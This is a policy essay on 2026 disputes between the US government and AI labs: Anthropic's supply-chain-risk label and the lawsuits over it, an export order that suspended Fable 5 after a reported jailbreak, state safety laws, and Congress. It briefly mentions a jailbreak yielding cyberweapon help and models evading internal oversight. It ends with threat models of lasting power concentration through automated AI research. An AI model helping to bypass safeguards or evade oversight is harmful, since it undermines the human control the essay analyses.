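US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

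That autumn the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

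Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The company had less power than that. It couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model already running on the department's systems. The restrictions were contract terms, which the department could have broken without Anthropic noticing. But Anthropic trained every new version, so it had influence over the models the military would use next.

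The department had a democratic argument for its "all lawful uses" clause. Congress and the courts would set the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, pointing to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". However, Hegseth had ordered the clause into the department's AI contracts by memorandum on 9 January 2026, without a vote in Congress.

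### An ultimatum with two threats

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president direct companies to meet national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

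Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memo, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

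Hegseth chose the label instead of the Defense Production Act, so the dispute did not test whether the government can force a lab to supply a model on terms the lab has rejected. Even a successful order under the Act might have given the government only the existing Claude. Training a version to work well in autonomous weapons would have required the cooperation of Anthropic's researchers.

### Two courts, two answers

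Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
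| Ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within three weeks of the lawsuit, and officials complied. In August she ruled that they had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The government later backed away from the claim in Michael's memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin's order left the department free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

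The Washington judges had a broader law to apply. The majority held that the government didn't need to show bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department couldn't keep using old versions forever. The department also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

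The majority's reasoning would cover almost any AI developer, because they all shape their models through training. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same would be true of whatever replaced Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the replacement's maker would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

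The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. After the California ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic therefore began December with one label struck down and the other still in force.

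### Who got what they wanted?

The Department of War didn't get unrestricted use of Claude, but it probably got most of what it wanted from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move to other models was nearly complete. That was about seven months after Trump's order, which had allowed six.

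Claude was harder to replace than an ordinary supplier's product. The military relied heavily on it to choose targets in Iran during the dispute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. The president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but Judge Lin blocked that instruction, and in April the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos Preview.

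The courts may have made it possible for Anthropic to refuse. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, mostly because contractors might have had to stop buying from it altogether. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers gave up much of that ban in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. A smaller company, or one without a quick injunction, might have had to accept the clause.

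Anthropic therefore controlled the terms on which it sold its product, but had little visible influence on how the military uses AI in general. Only Congress or the department could make a rule that binds every supplier.

### The order of 12 June

The second dispute was about whether Anthropic could offer two models at all. It began soon after Executive Order 14409, in which the government promised a voluntary review of new models.

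| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter and shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department exempts some users of Mythos 5; OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
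| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The letter required Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

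David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the government had known about these before the launch and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, shared them.

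Anthropic also said it had never relied on perfect safeguards. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes the company's approach as making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, while monitoring use to catch attacks. Whether that was good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack could do, and neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

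Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order. But less than two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that a grudge was not their only motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. The order lasted 18 days.

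If the partner was Amazon, the order also shows an unusual kind of influence over a lab, in which a supplier with technical knowledge could get officials to act without using any of its contractual rights. Amazon supplied Anthropic with computing power and owned part of the company, but a report to the government led to the shutdown.

### What the law allowed

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes new regulations. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department doesn't publish these letters, though they often come before broader public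 rules.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Rule 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

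US export law also covers some transfers inside the country. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An export order could therefore restrict what Anthropic shares with its own foreign staff.

The department's use of these powers was new in several respects. An earlier Biden administration rule, which the Trump administration dropped, had covered models' weights but not access to a running model. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled when customers used the model, so to reach those customers, the department had to treat remote access as an export.

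In the letter, the department assumed that it already had power over remote access. But it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the department this power, but the bill had not become law.

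The order also applied to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, whereas the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

Rozenshtein, writing before the legal grounds were public, thought the government had at least a plausible case. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might count as technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking. To block all access, the department would also need to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers,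 which the two sides disputed.

### Legion's lawsuit

TechSpot describes Legion LegalTech as a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers. The company had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued in its complaint that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

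The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably left the court with little to decide. Judges can still rule on a policy the government has dropped if the government might bring it back, a principle Judge Lin applied in Anthropic's case. But an order that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court before it ends. The withdrawal didn't settle whether remote access to a model counts as an export, so the department could make the same claim in another letter.

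### The same request to OpenAI

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the model for the general public. The same day, OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6. It called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases.

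Anthropic refused a request and then received an order. OpenAI agreed to the request it received, so officials never had to test whether they could force it to wait. The delays were similar in length. Fable 5 was out of general release for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 stayed in limited release for 13. But Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, while OpenAI's had to wait for a new one. A lab that expects officials to act may therefore prefer to let them set conditions before launch.

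### How much control did the government have?

The executive branch was very effective at stopping a product, and any customer could confirm that Fable 5 was no longer available. But its success depended on Anthropic keeping the weights on servers it controlled and choosing to obey the order. The order also didn't stop Anthropic from developing new models, and the company released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

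Officials knew much less than their confidence suggested. They apparently learned about the jailbreak from a private company. The Department of War's memo had also been wrong about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude on the department's own systems. In both disputes, the government depended on companies for facts about products it considered important to national security.

Lutnick could lift the order as easily as he had issued it. Officials had no published standard for deciding which models to stop, so a lab could not have checked in advance whether its safeguards were good enough.

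Neither dispute changed who ran Anthropic. The Department of War replaced the company as a supplier. Voters could eventually replace the president, but elections are a slow response to an 18-day order.

Congress had written the export and procurement laws, but officials decided when and how to use them. Section 3252 required Hegseth to notify congressional committees about the supply-chain label. He did, although Judge Lin found that his letters did not describe any less intrusive options. The June order did not need approval from Congress or a court before it took effect. The Commerce Department acted as though it had power over remote access while Congress was still considering whether to give it that power.

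### Was the state firmly in charge?

Transformer concludes that a company now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model, contrary to the idea that labs have escaped government control. Considerable evidence supports this. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours, and OpenAI accepted limits without receiving a letter. The appeals court in Washington then let the Department of War exclude a supplier that had rejected its terms. The absence of a formal licence may matter little if officials can get their way by asking.

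This seems right about the power to stop a release, but too strong as a claim about control in general. In February the executive failed to make Anthropic do what it wanted, despite threatening a boycott and a compulsory order. A government that can block a product may still be unable to choose how a lab trains the next one, or to make the lab build something its staff oppose.

Stopping a release also harms the government's own interests. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation involves this kind of loss, and customers such as Legion add to the loss.

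The "state" in these disputes was mostly a few executive branch officials, who had far more control over Anthropic in June than Congress did.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that officials should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessments found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order gave officials the power to block without an outside assessment or those protections.

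## What do legislatures, courts and voters still control?

Legislatures, courts and voters still have all their formal powers over AI, and they used several of them in 2025 and 2026. By early December 2026, California and New York each had a law setting safety rules for frontier models, but Congress had not passed one.

| Power | Recent use on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State law | New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
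| Federal budget | A 2025 plan to withhold money from states that regulate AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Subpoena | Democrats' promises for 2027 | Too early to tell |
| Confirmation | Votes on Pete Hegseth and Howard Lutnick in early 2025 | Both took office, over a year before they acted against Anthropic |
| Judicial review | Two rulings on Anthropic in August and September 2026 | Judges struck down one supply-chain label and upheld the other |
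| Elections | The midterms of 3 November 2026 | Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January |
| Local consent | 41 votes on data centres the same day | Voters sided against data centres in 40 |

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

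According to an analysis by the California Legislature, each of these companies must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but the lab still chooses what to promise. If it makes a major change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025). California can therefore enforce a lab's current framework, but not a standard chosen by the public.

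SB 53 also covers internal deployment. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will lead to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A lab's framework must cover the risk that a model it uses internally will evade the company's oversight. The lab must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

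These summaries are confidential, and the legislative tracking service Plural notes that the law exempts the assessments from public records requests. Labs may also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. So a few state officials will know more than voters do, but the law doesn't let them stop a lab from using a model internally in a way that worries them.

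Other parts of SB 53 require little of the leading labs. They must publish a report when they release a new model, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the system cards they already write can satisfy this requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general is probably the stronger deterrent.

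New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws cover only large frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* observes, and both require information about internal use. New York gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The bill legislators first passed in New York would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's changes removed that rule, so neither state's law requires labs to get approval before releasing a model.

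### The fight over state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and many in the industry have asked it to. The 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on such laws that would have used federal broadband money to make states comply, but the Senate removed it in July. Supporters then tried and failed to add an override to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law.

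In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the next proposal, a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks under federal law. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the bill because of the override.

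The strongest American laws on frontier models are state laws, and they remain in force because Congress has not agreed to override them. A single national standard could still be better than a patchwork of state laws, particularly if it came with a regulator that could examine models. Overriding the state laws without such a regulator would leave the public knowing less than it does now.

Congress has passed narrower AI laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The defence act for 2025 declared that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the one for 2026 required the Department of War to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI. None of these laws regulates how a lab trains a model or uses it internally.

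### Congress in September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies warned with increasing urgency about their own technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the companies "can self-police". Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Six months earlier, his administration had published a policy framework that left much of the work to Congress, in what Brookings called a series of "Congress should" bromides.

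Legislators had plenty of bills to choose from, but none had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026):

- The Obernolte–Trahan bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department. Trahan wanted it in the open "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for the risk that people could lose control of them.
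- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar on a bill they had not yet published.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the midterms.

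On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Labs would have had 30 days to report safety incidents, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. One objection blocks such a request, so the episode doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

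Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to address state laws too. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) contrasts the scene with the lunch Trump and Johnson were having across town with the heads of AI companies.

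### A pledge instead of a law

After that lunch, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment.
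2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

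A pledge has some advantages. The accord's first deadlines come about three months after the signing, while SB 53 took effect about a year after its introduction. The accord also covers monitoring during training and applies to Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips. A company that ignores the accord after signing it may find that awkward to explain to customers, investors or a jury.

But a company can leave a pledge when it becomes inconvenient, and Microsoft and Amazon never signed this one. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that break public promises to their customers, but it doesn't have to, and it would struggle to prove that a company hadn't "aimed" to hold a meeting.

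Like the labs under the accord, publicly traded American companies choose and pay their own auditors. But the law requires those companies' audits, and a public board that Congress created after the Enron scandal sets standards for their auditors and inspects the auditors' work. No such board oversees the labs' auditors. The accord also doesn't give Congress a right to read what the auditors find, so it may do little to raise the legislature's chance of knowing its options (E in Aghion and Tirole's model).

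A pledge can also reduce the pressure on legislators to regulate. Asked about regulation that day, Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and didn't commit to any bill. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

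Public bodies without a firm basis in law are also easier to redirect. The Commerce Department set up its AI testing centre without a statute and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, staff there were being asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Kelley (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would write some existing federal programmes into law. Congress could use such a law to specify whom the testers answer to.

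### Subpoenas, budgets and confirmations

Subpoenas may be the most useful power that Democrats gain in January 2027, because a committee can issue one without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A committee could demand a lab's records on internal deployment, which federal law does not require the lab to report. It could also ask whether officials had ever persuaded the lab to withhold a model.

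A company can delay Congress for months by refusing to hand over information. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute people for contempt of Congress. Classified test results would be harder still to get, because the executive branch would probably object even if the lab were willing to share them. Most companies prefer to negotiate, though, and an executive who lies in testimony to Congress commits a crime.

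Congress can pay for independent testers, or forbid agencies to buy models from companies that don't meet certain conditions, but it can't cut off the labs' funding the way it could have cut off the Manhattan Project's. Restricting agency purchases has become less effective as the labs' commercial revenue has grown. Anthropic's revenue kept rising after it lost the Department of War as a customer in 2026.

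The Senate's power over appointments works slowly. The Senate confirmed Hegseth and Lutnick in early 2025, and after that only the president could dismiss them, short of impeachment. The directors of the NSA and of national intelligence also need Senate approval. Senators could make a future nominee promise to tell them whenever officials ask a lab to delay a model.

### Why courts rarely settle these disputes

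Judges can act quickly when a company sues over a published order, as happened with Anthropic in March. They are less helpful when the government's influence is informal or secret.

One obstacle is standing, the rule that a person who sues must have suffered a specific injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who sued couldn't prove the agency would intercept their communications. Edward Snowden's first leaks appeared just over three months later. Someone who thinks the NSA has approved a dangerous model, or quietly blocked a useful one, would face a similar problem. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue merely because officials have ignored the legislature. A lab would have standing, but if it agreed to wait, it has no order to challenge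 and good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials.

Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security because they lack its access to intelligence and don't bear responsibility for a mistake. The majority in Washington deferred when it upheld the second label against Anthropic, although Judge Lin's ruling in California shows that deference has limits. The government can sometimes withhold secret evidence, and a judge may have to dismiss a case that depends on it. The lawsuit over the review framework is an attempt to overcome this kind of secrecy.

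Under the mootness doctrine, courts usually won't decide a dispute that has ended, so officials can avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order, as they did after Legion LegalTech sued.

A president can also delay enforcing a law that the courts have upheld. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, giving weight to the government's security concerns. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement for about a year while he arranged a deal. A law on frontier models could also go unenforced if enforcement depended on a president who disliked it. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states or injured people sue to enforce the law.

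### Votes on data centres

Voters have had more success controlling data centres than AI models. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. CNBC was therefore imprecise in describing all 41 measures as restrictions.

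The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. At least nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. A town's ban may just move a project to the next county.

Statewide restrictions are harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising to pause data centres until the state had passed new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits in September, possibly because he saw how voters felt. Nexus Hubbard, a site under construction in Texas, is meant mostly to serve Anthropic. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. New laws in Texas aren't certain, since Republicans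 kept the state Senate.

Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's plan for a large data centre there. They could replace the officials whose permission Meta needed, though they had no vote over who runs the company.

Control over data centres could slow the growth of computing power, but it gives voters no say in how a model behaves or who may use it. Many voters weren't trying to influence those things anyway. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and reports a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

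Stanciuc also mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. Such polls are better evidence of what voters think about the pace of AI than votes on data centres are, but they don't show how much economic growth or military advantage people would give up to slow AI down.

### Money and the midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence who would regulate them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came through super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. There were two main networks:

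- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so it would be hard to call the result a victory for deregulation.

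In November, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First opposed a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, but a candidate it had supported in an Alabama primary lost the general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of 12 competitive races with results by the next morning.

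Democrats had a very good year, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of spending. White also notes that most of the races were for safe seats, where a donation can win a legislator's goodwill without changing the result. Still, the industry couldn't buy the Congress it wanted. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics wasn't working.

How much AI itself mattered is less clear. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue. Both can be true, since voters can name several major factors. The results in the states may matter sooner than those in Washington, because Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers and state bills don't need Trump's signature.

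### Unable or unwilling?

September's warnings tested what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) called the federal government's "willingness and ability" to act. Most of the evidence so far is about willingness. Johnson feared a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, Cruz disliked a particular bill, and Trump claimed the government already had enough power. None of them argued the labs would ignore a law. California passed a law, and the Commerce Department got Fable 5 off the market within hours, which is strong evidence against the claim that elected governments can no longer act at all.

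Saying that Congress chose not to act is a little misleading, however, because a few people can make that choice for everyone else. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach a vote in the House. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. These rules can defeat a majority on AI, as they can on guns or immigration, so they don't show that power has passed to labs or security agencies.

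Members of Congress who had never heard of the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research did not choose to allow it. The same is true of internal models that labs haven't disclosed. The problem here is ignorance, which the new committee chairs could reduce with subpoenas.

The new Congress will be a better test. If it passes a law on frontier models and Trump vetoes it, an elected president will have made the decision. It would be much more worrying if such a law took effect and nobody in government could tell whether the labs were obeying it.

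## How could control become concentrated in a few hands for good?

A small group could control advanced AI permanently only if everyone else lost every realistic way of taking control back. Nothing in 2026 came close to this. The Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic after 18 days, the Department of War moved its work from Claude to other models, and voters gave the opposition control of both houses of Congress. But corrections like these depend on rival suppliers and on leaders needing other people's cooperation, and AI could weaken both conditions.

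Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, break the problem into three parts: AI helps a few people gain power, they use it to disempower most others, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Entrenchment is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people who can still overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement.

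Control could become permanently concentrated in a few hands by at least three routes. A lab could automate its own research and keep the results to itself, the state could absorb the labs, or labs and security agencies could come to depend on each other while outside checks lapse. Each route requires several steps and fails if any one of them fails.

### A lab automates its own research

| Step | What it needs |
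|---|---|
| AI takes over most of the lab's research | Models that can invent good methods as well as write code |
| Progress keeps accelerating | AI labour that grows faster than new ideas become harder to find |
| The lab keeps its best models inside | Enough money without selling them, and no leaks or thefts |
| The lab's lead grows | Rivals that can't quickly copy its results |
| Its leaders turn the lead into lasting power | Models that obey them, and a government that reacts too late |

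The case for the first two steps depends on how fast AI labour grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. It also estimates that each year AI companies could run about 25 times as many copies of a model of fixed ability as the year before, because such models were becoming ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power for running them was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

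Fast growth in labour doesn't guarantee accelerating progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which must have helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but only slightly, so the feedback died out. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would instead keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) frames the same question in terms of r, the returns to research effort. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. The paper cites historical estimates of r ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed at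 those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Several things could slow or prevent an explosion driven by software improvements alone. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that such an explosion can't happen. Training runs can take three months or more. Some research tasks may also prove hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which.

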